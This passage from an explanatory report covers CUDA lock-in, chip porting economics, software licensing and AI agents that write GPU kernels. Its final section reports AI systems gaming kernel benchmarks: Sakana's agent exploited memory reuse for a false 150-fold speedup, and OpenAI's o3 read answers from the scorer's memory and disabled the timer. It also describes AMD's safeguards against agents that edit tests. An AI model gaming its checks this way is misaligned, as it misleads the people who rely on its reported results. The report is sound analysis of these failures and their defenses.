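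Few buyers could recover the cost of such a port. Suppose, hypothetically, that it costs $20 million in engineers' time and that a chip costs $25,000. A company that needs 20,000 chips spends $500 million on them, so the port saves money overall if using AMD's chips cuts that bill by more than 4%. A company that needs 200 chips spends only $5 million and could not recover the cost of the port even if AMD's chips were free. It has to wait for the improvements Meta has contributed to PyTorch and ROCm to reach it, or for cheaper ways to port. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reports one such case, in which an AI model did in days what had taken up to a year.

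### Who writes the code in llama.cpp

llama.cpp, which SCALE and ZLUDA use as a test, lets people run language models on their own computers. Georgi Gerganov started it in March 2023 for ordinary processors, and by March 2026 it had separate code for 17 kinds of hardware. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) uses the project's complete public history to examine who wrote which code.

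They collected all 7,681 changes that the project's maintainers had accepted over those three years. They sorted each change by the files it touched, then identified its author's employer from membership of the project's core team, email addresses and GitHub profiles. They also looked at how often people downloaded the ready-made version for each kind of chip:

| Code for | Accepted changes | Share of downloads |
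|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (CUDA) | about 800 | 24.3% |
| Apple (Metal) | about 420 | 8.7% |
| Intel (SYCL) | about 280 | 4.5% |
| Huawei (CANN) | about 130 | 6.3% |
| AMD | fewer than 130 | 5.5% |

Nvidia's engineers wrote only a small part of the CUDA code. The largest contributor was a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, working as an individual, and the core team and other companies wrote most of the rest. As with the convolution code of 2014 and 2015, other people tuned software for Nvidia's chips at no cost to Nvidia. They did it because so many users owned those chips.

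AMD and the Chinese chip maker Moore Threads were among the other contributors. A former Nvidia executive in China founded Moore Threads, and its language, MUSA, copies CUDA's commands as HIP does. It also has a converter for CUDA source, called Musify. Neither company wrote a complete version of llama.cpp's GPU code for its own chips. Each added a thin layer to the CUDA code, mostly in a file of substitutions such as these:

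```
for AMD:            #define cudaMalloc hipMalloc
for Moore Threads:  #define cudaMalloc musaMalloc
```

When somebody builds llama.cpp for an AMD card, the compiler replaces `cudaMalloc` with `hipMalloc`. The kernels are in one shared set of files, so a new feature or bug fix in the CUDA code usually reaches all three companies' cards at the same time. AMD's low count in the table is therefore misleading, because its users also benefit from most of the 800 changes to the CUDA code. But developers tune kernels by testing them on the cards they own, and more of them own Nvidia cards.

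Nvidia contributed more to the code for Vulkan, Khronos's newer API for graphics and computing, which runs on every major company's GPUs. Nvidia's share of the changes rose from late 2024 and reached about half in 2026. One of its changes added support for a matrix multiplication method that works only with Nvidia's chips and drivers, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version for all chips could follow. Lee and colleagues see this as an attempt to steer the open alternative towards Nvidia's hardware. But the change also made software faster for Nvidia's customers, and chip makers were adding private extensions to OpenGL for that reason in the 1990s. Nvidia's motive is hard to establish from a list of changes.

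Each change also counts the same, whether it fixes a spelling mistake or adds a thousand lines. The download figures leave out people who compile the program themselves or get it inside another application. The study covers home computers, and Apple would hardly appear in a similar table for data centres.

### Following Nvidia's schedule

A rival that copies CUDA makes it easier for customers to try its chips. It doesn't have to persuade anyone to learn a new language, and it can use some of the code that other people write for Nvidia's chips. The drawback is that Nvidia decides what the language will contain and when.

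According to AMD's notes for ROCm 10, the release's largest investment was in libraries that move data between GPUs. The main one, RCCL, incorporates code from Nvidia's NCCL, and AMD was updating it from NCCL version 2.28.3 to 2.30.4. AMD was still trying to bring a second library up to version 3.6.5 of Nvidia's equivalent. The list of changes for ZLUDA 6 likewise includes compatibility with CUDA 13.1. AMD and Janik can finish such work only after Nvidia has published the new version, and Nvidia's engineers can start on the next one long before that.

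Nvidia's hardware decisions also affect its competitors through software. In 2020 Nvidia introduced TF32, a number format that is a faster substitute for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and many AI programs now rely on it. AMD's MI350X has no circuits for TF32 and emulates it with several other operations, which is another reason Meta found the chip's matrix multiplication slower. AMD could have added TF32 circuits, but they would have taken up part of the chip.

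A good copy can also discourage developers from writing for the copier's own system. IBM's OS/2 could run Windows programs in 1992, so software companies had little reason to produce OS/2 versions. Similarly, a developer whose CUDA code already works on AMD's cards gains little by learning HIP. But a company that starts by copying can sometimes set the standard later. AMD had been making processors that ran Intel's instructions since the 1980s when it announced its own 64-bit version of them in 1999. The first chips to use it went on sale in 2003, and Intel adopted it the following year. AMD had a licence from Intel and a large share of the market, but it has neither advantage with CUDA.

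AMD would probably do worse by competing with its own language, as it tried to do from 2006 to 2015, than by copying CUDA. It can limit its dependence on CUDA by copying it where old code matters and putting more effort into frameworks, where developers write most new AI code without using AMD's or Nvidia's commands.

### What the law allows

The licence for Nvidia's CUDA toolkit lets developers use it only to make programs for systems with Nvidia GPUs. It also forbids reverse engineering or decompiling anything the toolkit produces to translate it for another company's hardware. Nvidia had put the second rule online by 2021, but few people noticed it until March 2024, when a programmer found it in the files that come with the toolkit.

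The ban on translation seems to target tools like ZLUDA, which start from the output of Nvidia's compiler, rather than HIPIFY and SCALE, which start from the programmer's own source code. It is unclear whether the ban applies even to ZLUDA, because PTX is a documented language and it is debatable whether translating it counts as decompiling. A licence also binds only people who accept it, and someone who runs a purchased program through ZLUDA may never have installed the toolkit.

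Copyright could matter even where no licence applies, because SCALE and ZLUDA have to use the exact names of Nvidia's commands. The US Supreme Court considered similar copying in *Google v. Oracle* in 2021. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of Oracle's Java API for its Android phones. These lines named and organised the functions, and Google wrote its own code to carry them out. The court ruled six to two that this was fair use. Google had taken only what programmers needed to apply their existing skills to a new kind of device, and the court feared that enforcing the copyright would let Oracle limit future creativity.

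The judges assumed, without deciding, that copyright protects APIs, and found the copying fair on the facts. Wilt thinks the ruling essentially put proprietary APIs "on the same footing" as standard ones. That may be too optimistic for AMD, because Java had done poorly on smartphones, while AMD's chips compete with Nvidia's for the same customers. A court might therefore find more harm to Nvidia than the judges found to Java's owner. AMD could reply that programmers' years of experience with CUDA deserve the same consideration as their experience with Java.

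The Court of Justice of the European Union had gone further in 2012, in *SAS Institute v. World Programming*. SAS sold statistical software with its own programming language. World Programming bought a copy, studied how it behaved and wrote a competing program that ran the same scripts, without seeing SAS's source code. The court held that the copyright in a program does not cover what the program does, its programming language or the format of its data files. It also held that a buyer may observe and test a program to work out the ideas behind it, and that a licence cannot remove this right. The court left open whether copyright might protect a language as a separate work, and it warned that copying from SAS's manual could infringe copyright.

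But SAS also sued in the United States, where an appeals court in 2017 upheld a judgment of about $79 million against World Programming, partly because the company had broken the licence's ban on reverse engineering. *Google v. Oracle* would not necessarily have helped, since it dealt with copyright, not contracts. A company that accepted Nvidia's terms and then translated CUDA programs might therefore be safe in Europe but liable in the United States for the same work.

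Nobody appears to have tested those terms in court, and Nvidia has not sued AMD over HIP in the ten years since its release. A legal threat did set ZLUDA back, but it came from AMD, its former sponsor. As with the Glide wrappers, the people who have translated the most finished programs are hobbyists with little money, so suing them would hardly be worth the expense. A cloud company that offered the same service to thousands of customers would be a more attractive target, but none has done so yet.

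## Frameworks, compilers and chips designed by large buyers, 2015 to 2026

Most people who develop AI models write in a framework such as PyTorch, so whether they can change chips depends on the software beneath that framework. The largest buyers of AI computing have been rebuilding that software since about 2015, writing compilers that produce code for several kinds of chip. Some have also designed their own chips.

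### One line of PyTorch on three chips

This line multiplies two matrices and replaces any negative results with zero, a common step in neural networks:

```
y = torch.relu(x @ w)
```

If `x` and `w` each have 4,096 rows and columns, the multiplication takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. The programmer chooses the chip elsewhere in the program, for example with `model.to("cuda")`, and PyTorch then handles the line in one of two ways.

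In eager mode, PyTorch runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it. To multiply matrices, it looks up the function for the chosen device in a table. For an Nvidia GPU, that function calls Nvidia's cuBLAS library, and for an AMD GPU it calls AMD's equivalent. PyTorch still names the AMD device `cuda` so that existing programs run without changes. It then runs a second function for `relu`, which reads all 16.8 million results from memory and writes them back.

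In compiled mode, PyTorch looks at more of the program before running it:

1. It records the operations as a graph and breaks complicated ones into simpler ones.
2. For a GPU, PyTorch's compiler writes kernels in a language called Triton. It can time several kernels for the multiplication against the vendor's library and keep the fastest. It can also attach the `relu` to the end of the multiplication, which saves a trip to memory.
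3. Triton's own compiler turns the kernels into PTX for Nvidia's chips or into AMD's instructions.
4. For a TPU, Google's AI chip, PyTorch hands the graph to a Google compiler called XLA, which does the work of the second and third steps.

Recent TPUs multiply matrices on a grid of 256 by 256 small circuits. XLA cuts `w` into 256 squares of that size. The chip loads one square into the grid and streams rows of `x` through it, and each circuit multiplies two numbers, adds the product to a running total and passes the total to its neighbour. The three routes compare as follows:

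| | Nvidia GPU | AMD GPU | Google TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device name in PyTorch | `cuda` | `cuda` | `tpu` |
| Ready-made multiplication | cuBLAS | hipBLASLt | XLA |
| Generated kernels | Triton, then PTX | Triton, then AMD's instructions | XLA |
| Circuits used | Tensor Cores | Matrix Cores | 256 × 256 grid |

The programmer changes at most one word, but somebody has to write and tune everything in the last three rows for each chip.

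### XLA, Triton and TileLang

Google announced XLA in 2017 and released JAX, a framework built around it, at the end of 2018. The first time a program calls a function marked for compilation, JAX runs the function with placeholders to record its operations and the size of each array. XLA then compiles the recorded operations for a TPU or a GPU. On a TPU, software has to plan most data movement in advance, and XLA can do that well only if it knows the array sizes. If a size changes, XLA usually has to compile the function again. Many PyTorch users dislike these restrictions because they are used to feeding in text of any length and printing intermediate values.

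PyTorch 2 added its compiler in March 2023. Its developers tested the compiler on 163 open-source models and found that it worked on 93% of them and made training 43% faster on average on Nvidia's A100. The compiler generates GPU kernels in Triton, so other chip makers can run them by supplying a Triton compiler, as AMD and Intel have done.

OpenAI released Triton in 2021, at first only for Nvidia's GPUs. A CUDA kernel describes the work of one thread, while a Triton kernel describes the work of a whole block of threads on a rectangular piece of data, called a tile. The core of a matrix multiplication looks like this:

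```
for k in range(0, K, 64):
    a = tl.load(a_ptrs)        # 128 x 64 tile of the first matrix
    b = tl.load(b_ptrs)        # 64 x 128 tile of the second
    total += tl.dot(a, b)
    a_ptrs += 64 * a_stride
    b_ptrs += 64 * b_stride
```

The compiler, not the programmer, decides which thread handles which number and when to use shared memory. OpenAI reported that a full kernel took fewer than 25 lines and matched cuBLAS's performance on 16-bit numbers.

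TileLang, which researchers at Peking University started, also works on tiles but lets the programmer decide where to keep each one and how to overlap copying with arithmetic. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek published key kernels for a September 2025 model in both TileLang and CUDA, and recommended the TileLang versions for research. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says TileLang and AI coding tools have made this kind of software easier to develop, according to 凤凰网科技's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article.

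### Where hand-tuned code is still faster

Attention, the step in which a language model compares each word with the others, shows the limits of these compilers. FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, makes these comparisons in small blocks that fit in the chip's fast memory. Its second version reached only about 35% of the H100's peak speed. Developers rewrote it in 2024 to use instructions new to that chip, and this third version reached 75%.

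Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, needed another redesign of FlashAttention. In March 2026 Ted Zadouri, Tri Dao and colleagues reported that FlashAttention-4 was up to 2.7 times as fast on Nvidia's B200 as a version written in Triton, and up to 1.3 times as fast as the version in Nvidia's cuDNN library. Outsiders can write faster code than Nvidia's engineers, but this code was for one family of Nvidia's chips.

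Suppose a program spends 20% of its time in a hand-tuned kernel. Replacing that kernel with one 2.7 times as slow would make the whole program take 34% longer. A rival chip with equally good hardware but only the slower kind of kernel would therefore cost more per job than Nvidia's chip, even at a 20% discount. The gap varies by chip and program, and a Triton compiler can improve after a new chip comes out. But new chips arrive every year or two, so part of the industry is always using chips that general-purpose compilers haven't caught up with.

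Google's and Amazon's chips also sometimes need special kernels. Programmers can write these in Pallas, an extension of JAX, for Google's TPU, or in a language called NKI for Amazon's Trainium. Kernels tuned this way also create switching costs, because a company that moves from CUDA to NKI still depends on one chip maker's language.

### Chips with a guaranteed first user

Google could start making AI chips without attracting outside developers because it wrote the software itself and ran the chips in its own data centres. In 2013 its engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would have to double its data centres' computing capacity. Its first AI chip, the TPU, was in use by 2015. Norman Jouppi and colleagues reported in 2017 that it ran trained neural networks about 15 to 30 times as fast as the GPU and CPU they compared it with. They tested six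 applications, which represented 95% of Google's demand for running such networks. Google's engineers could therefore tune the chip for a few large programs rather than the thousands that a general-purpose chip has to run.

Google's second TPU, introduced in 2017, could train models as well as run them. Cloud customers could rent it from 2018, when Google had already been using TPUs itself for several years.

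Amazon bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015 and later introduced two AI chips, first Inferentia for running trained models and then Trainium for training them. It used Inferentia for its Alexa voice assistant but had less AI work of its own than Google. Much of the additional demand came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and in which Amazon invested billions of dollars. In November 2024 Anthropic said its engineers were writing low-level kernels for Trainium and contributing to Amazon's software, so one large customer was doing some of the work that thousands of independent developers had done for CUDA.

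It did not bring in Amazon's other customers. Business Insider has reported that Amazon's internal documents describe CUDA as a major obstacle to the adoption of Trainium and Inferentia. According to its 2024 report, one of these documents put customers' use of Trainium in 2023 at 0.5% of their use of Nvidia's GPUs. This is better evidence than most complaints about CUDA, because Amazon's customers could rent either chip from the same company, often paying less for Trainium, so distribution doesn't explain such a large difference. However, Amazon's staff had some reason to blame a competitor's software, and the first Trainium was weaker than the H100.

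### PyTorch on TPUs and Trainium

Google first offered a version of PyTorch for TPUs in 2020. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026), a post from the Google team behind its replacement, lists its faults. Programmers had to change their source code to mark the parts to compile, compiling was very slow, and there was no eager mode. The software also did not keep up with changes to PyTorch. This helps explain why so many PyTorch functions failed on TPUs in the 2023 tests.

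Google began TorchTPU in mid-2025 with Meta's PyTorch team and published the code on 20 October 2026. Moving a program is supposed to take one change, from `.to("cuda")` to `.to("tpu")`. The 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, now run this way. TorchTPU supports about 450 basic operations, from which PyTorch can build many others. One engineer would need about four years to implement all 450 at the earlier guess of two days each, not counting tuning.

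Amazon released a public test version of TorchNeuron, its equivalent for Trainium, on the same day. The change is again one word, `neuron`, as the complete training loop in *Introducing TorchNeuron* (Simpson, 2026) shows. TorchNeuron works on Trainium2 and Trainium3 but not on Amazon's older chips. According to a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개* (2026), the compiled mode has to compile again for each new input size. Amazon and Hugging Face therefore advise users to pad inputs to a few standard lengths. If a program pads a text of 700 word pieces to 1,024, almost a third of the positions are padding.

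Running a model is also much easier than running it fast. Google's team warns that changing one word won't bring a model to a TPU's peak speed, because its sizes and operations may suit a GPU. For instance, many models do part of their attention arithmetic in strips 64 numbers wide, which fill only a quarter of the width of a 256-wide grid. Some models may need a different design or custom kernels, according to EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026). EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans TorchNeuron Beta to Bring PyTorch to Trainium Chips* (2026) mentions that the speech company Deepgram reported gains on Trainium2 after months of tuning.

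With these projects, PyTorch has come to resemble Direct3D, but nobody has Microsoft's power to require every chip to support the same features. A PyTorch program that runs on every chip may therefore still be well suited to only one.

### Outside customers

In November 2026 ServerNews' *Без CUDA никуда?* (2026) relayed an investment column arguing that Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle might undermine Nvidia's software advantage. The column combined Google and Meta's work on TorchTPU with a separate plan by Oracle (2026), announced on 27 October, to offer TPUs to its cloud customers. Those chips will not arrive until 2027, and the companies have not disclosed their number or price, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026). The Oracle deal is therefore evidence of what the companies expect, but no customer has yet moved because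 of it.

Until recently, customers who wanted TPUs usually had to rent them from Google. This could put buyers off no matter how good the software was, because they could rent Nvidia's chips from any large cloud company or buy them outright. Google now sells complete TPU systems for customers' data centres, and ServerNews reports that Amazon is also ready to sell Trainium to other operators.

Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said in October that the company had more than 100 "significant" TPU customers and that sales of TPU systems were contributing meaningfully to growth (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). He didn't give a sales figure or define "significant". Alphabet expects most of the revenue from its existing system contracts to come in 2027. Amazon said in February 2026 that its Trainium and Graviton processors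 together were bringing in more than $10 billion a year, but that figure includes sales from Graviton, a general-purpose processor that doesn't compete with CUDA.

Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that about $400 billion of the company's roughly $800 billion in computing commitments is tied to TPUs. Only $161.2 billion of this is for leases of TPU systems. Another $114.5 billion is for Google's cloud, without a breakdown by chip, and the rest is an estimate of what Anthropic could spend from 2028 to 2031. Google and Amazon are both investors in Anthropic, so it is not an independent customer choosing chips on merit alone.

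Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, yet Parekh relays a report that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs and has advertised for an engineer to lead the tuning of its models on them, for both training and inference. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in August that OpenAI had committed to spending about $600 billion on Nvidia's servers by 2030. OpenAI seems to be adding a supplier without leaving Nvidia. Game players in the 1990s rarely had several rival 3D cards, whereas a company with hundreds of thousands of chips can use three or four kinds at once. It can also point to the possibility of moving more work to another supplier when it negotiates prices.

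### When a port pays

As with a move to AMD's chips, only large buyers can recover the cost of a port themselves. Suppose a rival's chips do the same work for 20% less, and moving costs $50 million in engineers' time:

| Budget for Nvidia's chips | Saving | Cost of the port | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $200 million | $50 million | $150 million gain |
| $250 million | $50 million | $50 million | Breaks even |
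| $1 million | $200,000 | $50 million | $49.8 million loss |

If the rival's price is 20% lower but its chips are 10% slower, the saving on the same work falls to about 11%, and the buyer needs a budget of $450 million to break even. The threshold rises further if the port also needs a permanent team of engineers.

The calculation changes if the chip's owner pays for the port. Suppose Google spends the $50 million on software that works for everyone, and 100 customers with budgets of $10 million each use it. Together they save $200 million, although none of them could have justified the work alone. Google therefore has a good reason to write TorchTPU and give it away. Nvidia followed the same reasoning when it gave away CUDA's libraries. The third buyer can also eventually move if it needs only standard models, but it would still have to pay for testing and for any code that the shared software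 doesn't cover.

### Training, inference and new research

Companies can usually change chips more easily for inference than for training. A company that serves one model runs the same few dozen kernels billions of times, which makes tuning them for a new chip worthwhile. It can also compare the new chip's outputs with the old one's and move a small share of its users first. Open-source programs such as vLLM and SGLang already serve popular models on several companies' chips. Training a large model, by contrast, may require thousands of chips to work in step for weeks, and a fault in a few can stop the run or gradually spoil the result.

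DeepSeek's experience fits this difference. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, failed to complete a successful run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and gone back to Nvidia for training while using Huawei for inference. The reported causes included unstable chips, slow connections between chips, and weaker software, so the lack of CUDA explains only part of the failure.

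Google and Anthropic have trained leading models on TPUs, so training does not always require CUDA. Both companies have engineers who can write the missing code and budgets large enough to justify writing it.

Marshall Choy, an executive at the AI chip company Rebellions, told Business Insider that CUDA was no longer decisive in inference. He has a commercial interest in that claim, but it is plausible for widely used models. Most AI computing may still be hard to move to other chips, because much of it isn't spent on serving customers. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers and most of the rest on research and development, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Research and development includes some inference, because researchers also run models to test them and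 to produce examples for further training.

CUDA probably still matters most for new research code. The 5,000 models that run on TorchTPU are popular, so they mostly use operations for which somebody has already written code. `.to("tpu")` cannot move a new operation that a researcher has written as a CUDA kernel. If the idea works, others will download the CUDA version first, as they downloaded Krizhevsky's code after AlexNet. Frontier's *AWS TorchNeuron Opens PyTorch to Trainium. NVIDIA’s Hardest Lock-In Survives* (2026), an analyst firm's report, lists CUDA-specific kernels, gaps in the test version and the economics of running the chips among the factors that still decide whether companies can switch.

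Scientific software has a related problem because much of it lies outside any AI framework. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (Behler, Ceriotti and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that predict the forces between atoms and run inside simulation programs. It lists adapting these established programs to modern accelerators among the field's practical challenges. The paper does not single out CUDA, but a laboratory whose simulation already runs on Nvidia's GPUs gains little from a TPU that can run only the neural network.

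Buyers seldom publish their reasons, so there is little direct evidence that CUDA decided a purchase. The buyers most likely to have chosen Nvidia because of CUDA are small companies and laboratories with their own kernels. They would have to pay to port those kernels, and their hardware budgets are too small for the savings from switching to cover that cost.

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia argues that the move to inference makes its software more valuable. Ankit Patel, a vice president there, told Business Insider that demand for deep tuning of the whole system, from chip to application, would grow as companies ran more models and AI agents. Chris Lattner, whose company Modular now belongs to Qualcomm, agrees that tuning for production matters because it lowers the cost of running AI at scale, and he considers it the harder part of chip software.

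The benchmarks partly support Patel. In SemiAnalysis's tests, several inference techniques worked badly together on AMD's chips, including 4-bit arithmetic, spreading parts of a model over many chips, and using one set of chips to read prompts and another to write answers. These techniques depend on each other, and they need a suitable network and a suitable program for assigning the work as well as a good kernel library. But Meta got good results by tuning its own models and kernels for AMD's chips, so Nvidia is not the only company that can do this kind of work.

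Google makes almost the same argument for its own product. Kurian describes a TPU system as hardware, compilers and optical networking that Google sells as one package. If inference rewards companies that design these parts together, it should help Google as well as Nvidia and put more pressure on firms that sell a chip and leave the software to others.

Independent comparisons of TPUs with Nvidia's chips are harder to find. Google says TorchTPU reached up to 52% of a TPU's peak speed when training a small model, Qwen3-8B, and that one Indian customer's inference throughput more than quadrupled, according to 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026). In 2024, Meta reported 38% to 43% of peak speed for a model about 50 times larger, trained on up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100s. These figures suggest that PyTorch can now use a TPU well, but they come from different models. A buyer also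 needs to know what each chip costs. The customer's gain is even harder to interpret without knowing how well its earlier system worked.

In December 2025 Nvidia also released CUDA Tile, which offers programmers the convenience of Triton within CUDA. They write kernels in Python as operations on tiles of data, and Nvidia's compiler assigns the work to threads and Tensor Cores. A new intermediate language serves the same purpose as PTX does for older kernels, so the same program should run on later Nvidia chips. The first version worked only on Blackwell. Nvidia published the code for the intermediate language, so another company could in principle translate programs from it for a different chip, as ZLUDA does with PTX.

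A programmer who chooses CUDA Tile over Triton gets earlier access to new Nvidia hardware but again writes code that officially runs only on Nvidia's chips. FlashAttention-4 uses CuTe DSL, another of Nvidia's Python tools, because it needed control over Blackwell's new circuits, which suggests that many programmers will accept this tradeoff. Nvidia has also connected Triton to its new intermediate code, which may make portable kernels faster on Nvidia's chips without making them less portable.

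## AI models that write GPU code, 2025 and 2026

A new AI chip needs many tuned kernels before it can compete with Nvidia's, and few engineers can write them well. Since 2025 companies have been giving this work to AI agents, language models that can run programs, read the results and try again. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that one of its models had moved part of the company's software to AMD's chips in about three days, work that normally takes 6 to 12 months.

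An agent usually starts with a slow but correct version of an operation, such as a few lines of PyTorch, and then goes through a loop:

1. The agent writes a kernel in CUDA, HIP, Triton or another language that the chip supports.
2. A compiler translates it. If the compiler reports errors, the agent corrects the code.
3. A test program runs the new kernel and the original on the same random inputs and compares their answers.
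4. If the answers agree, the program times both versions. It discards a few warm-up runs, which tend to be slow, and averages the rest.
5. The agent reads the times, and often a report on where the chip was waiting for data, and writes another version.

An agent can repeat this hundreds of times overnight. The method suits kernels because a computer can check their correctness and speed without a person's help. But the loop keeps whatever scores best in the third and fourth steps, so a mistake in the test can produce a worthless kernel with an excellent score.

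### KernelBench

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, February 2025) uses 250 tasks to test how well AI models write GPU code. Some are single operations, some are short sequences of operations, and the hardest are whole neural networks. The main score, fast_p, is the share of tasks for which a model's kernel is correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch's version. If 50 of the 250 kernels are correct and faster than PyTorch, and 10 of those are more than twice as fast, fast_1 is 20% and fast_2 is 4%.

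The first scores were low. According to a summary in *AutoSci* (2026), a paper about an AI research system, the best model's fast_1 on one attempt was 12% for single operations, 36% for sequences and 12% for whole networks. When the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 could revise its code over ten rounds, its score on sequences rose from 36% to 72%. The models rarely used Nvidia's fast Tensor Cores.

Sequences were probably easier because combining their steps is a simple way to save time. Suppose a program multiplies every number in a long list by 2, adds 1 and replaces negative results with zero. In eager mode, PyTorch reads the list from memory and writes it back three times. A single kernel that does all three steps reads and writes it once, so it can be up to three times as fast with the same arithmetic. But PyTorch's compiler makes the same improvement automatically, so an agent that beats eager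 mode may not have improved on what users already had.

*KernelBench-Verified* (July 2026), a stricter version of the test, compares models' kernels with compiled PyTorch as well as eager mode. The models could beat eager mode when memory speed was the limit, but they rarely beat compiled code when arithmetic speed was. There is less to gain in the second case. Based on SemiAnalysis's 2024 tests of matrix multiplication, a perfect kernel would have been only 1.37 times as fast as the existing one on Nvidia's H100, but about 2.1 times as fast on AMD's MI300X. Automatic tuning should therefore help most on chips whose kernels people have tuned least, which would benefit Nvidia's rivals.

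### Sakana's 150-fold speedup

On 20 February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models wrote kernels and repeatedly improved the best ones. Sakana said the system had made common PyTorch operations run 10 to 100 times as fast. Programmers who tried the published kernels soon found that one listed as 150 times as fast as PyTorch was about three times slower. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, reported that one of the company's models had found the fault in 11 seconds.

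The kernel was supposed to multiply two matrices that contain only zeros above the diagonal. It seems to have passed the test like this:

1. The test program ran PyTorch's version first. PyTorch multiplied the matrices, then made a second copy of the product with everything above the diagonal set to zero. The product already had zeros there, so the two copies were identical.
2. The program kept the second copy as the right answer. PyTorch released the memory that held the first copy but did not erase it.
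3. The new code asked for memory to hold its own answer and received the block that PyTorch had just released.
4. The faulty kernel did almost none of the multiplication, so the old, correct answer stayed in place.
5. The test program found that the two answers matched and recorded a very short time.

Filling the memory with meaningless numbers before each run would have exposed the kernel. Within days, Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited the test code's use of memory and found other loopholes. The company tightened its tests and said it would revise its paper. Later that year, its researchers published a new benchmark designed to resist such exploits.

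A test can also accept wrong answers if it allows too large an error. Softmax, a common operation in language models, turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. If the list has 16,384 entries, the average share is about 0.00006, so a test that accepts errors of up to 0.01 would usually pass a kernel that returned only zeros. *The FM Agent* (2025), which describes a general-purpose research agent, used a limit of 0.0001 for KernelBench instead of 0.01. The stricter limit would catch the false softmax if any share exceeded 0.0001. The paper also increased the timed runs from 10 to 128 and the warm-up runs from 1 to 32, so that a few unusual runs would matter less.

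Timing GPU code is difficult because the GPU runs it in the background. The main processor launches a kernel and carries on, so the test program has to wait for the GPU to finish before it stops the clock. If the kernel takes 2 milliseconds and the launch takes 0.01, code that prevents the wait will look 200 times as fast as it is. In June 2025, the evaluator METR described asking OpenAI's o3 model for a fast kernel and getting code that found the right answer in the scoring program's memory, returned it, and disabled the wait that the timer depended on.

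In *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, a report for SemiAnalysis, Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) found that guarding against such tricks had become a meaningful part of AMD's work on kernel agents. AMD's agent GEAK at one point mistakenly scored the old kernel instead of its new one. AMD has since added a setting that discards any changes an agent makes to the test files. Another of its tools looks for programs that simply print "PASS" and kernels that secretly call one of AMD's tuned libraries.

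### Results on several companies' chips

Newer systems put a language model inside a longer search, and some of them target chips other than Nvidia's. AMD built GEAK for its own GPUs. Researchers at Stanford and Amazon built AccelOpt for Amazon's Trainium. Meta's KernelEvolve writes kernels for Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs and for MTIA, a chip Meta designed itself, and Nvidia has an agent that improves attention kernels. They have reported these results:

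| Date | System | Chip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | GEAK | AMD GPUs | Up to 63% of kernels correct, up to 2.59 times as fast as the reference |
| November 2025 | AccelOpt | Trainium2 | Average speed rose from 45% to 59% of the chip's peak |
| December 2025 | KernelEvolve | Nvidia, AMD and Meta | All 160 PyTorch operations correct on each of three kinds of chip |
| March 2026 | Nvidia's agent | Nvidia B200 | Up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 |
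| July 2026 | GEAK | AMD MI355X | 21.8% gain for a complete AI service |

These scores measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems. KernelEvolve's result is the most relevant to lock-in, because missing operations had kept frameworks from running on new chips. It covers 480 combinations of operation and chip, and Meta says its system can write kernels in hours that used to take weeks. According to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity*, Meta uses three kinds of chip partly to avoid depending on one supplier, so it had a strong reason to build such a tool.

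A gain on a single kernel is also smaller when measured across a whole program. In May 2025 Google reported that its AlphaEvolve agent had made a matrix multiplication kernel 23% faster, which cut training time for its Gemini model by 1%. The 21.8% gain on AMD's MI355X is more impressive because it applies to the whole service. If the chip does 21.8% more work in the same time, each job costs about 18% less.

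Shan and colleagues describe how AMD gets such gains. The Hyperloom program measures a running service, finds the kernels that take the most time and assigns agents such as GEAK to improve them. It accepts a new kernel only if the complete service runs better with it. Hyperloom takes its speed target from a competitor's published score in SemiAnalysis's benchmark. It does not always succeed, and the improvement stopped at about 10% on one kind of matrix multiplication, common in models that send each word to a few specialised sub-networks. AMD's software chief, Anush Elangovan, described the system to Bronsdon (2026), in *Tuning GPU Performance with AI Agents*, as a search that continues after the first good result.

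### Claude on AMD's MI355X

Shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, its co-founder and chief compute officer, Tom Brown, told investors that Claude Mythos Preview had got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days "with basically no human intervention", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Cut AMD Chip Switch to Three Days* (2026). 快科技's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a slide comparing the three days with 6 to 12 months for the traditional method. Mythos wrote or ported nearly 100% of the kernels.

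According to a note on the slide, the model had only got prompt processing working for one Anthropic model on the MI355X, at a useful level of performance. Anthropic did not say how fast "useful" was, or how the result compared with its Nvidia chips. The three days of work did not include training or everything needed to serve customers.

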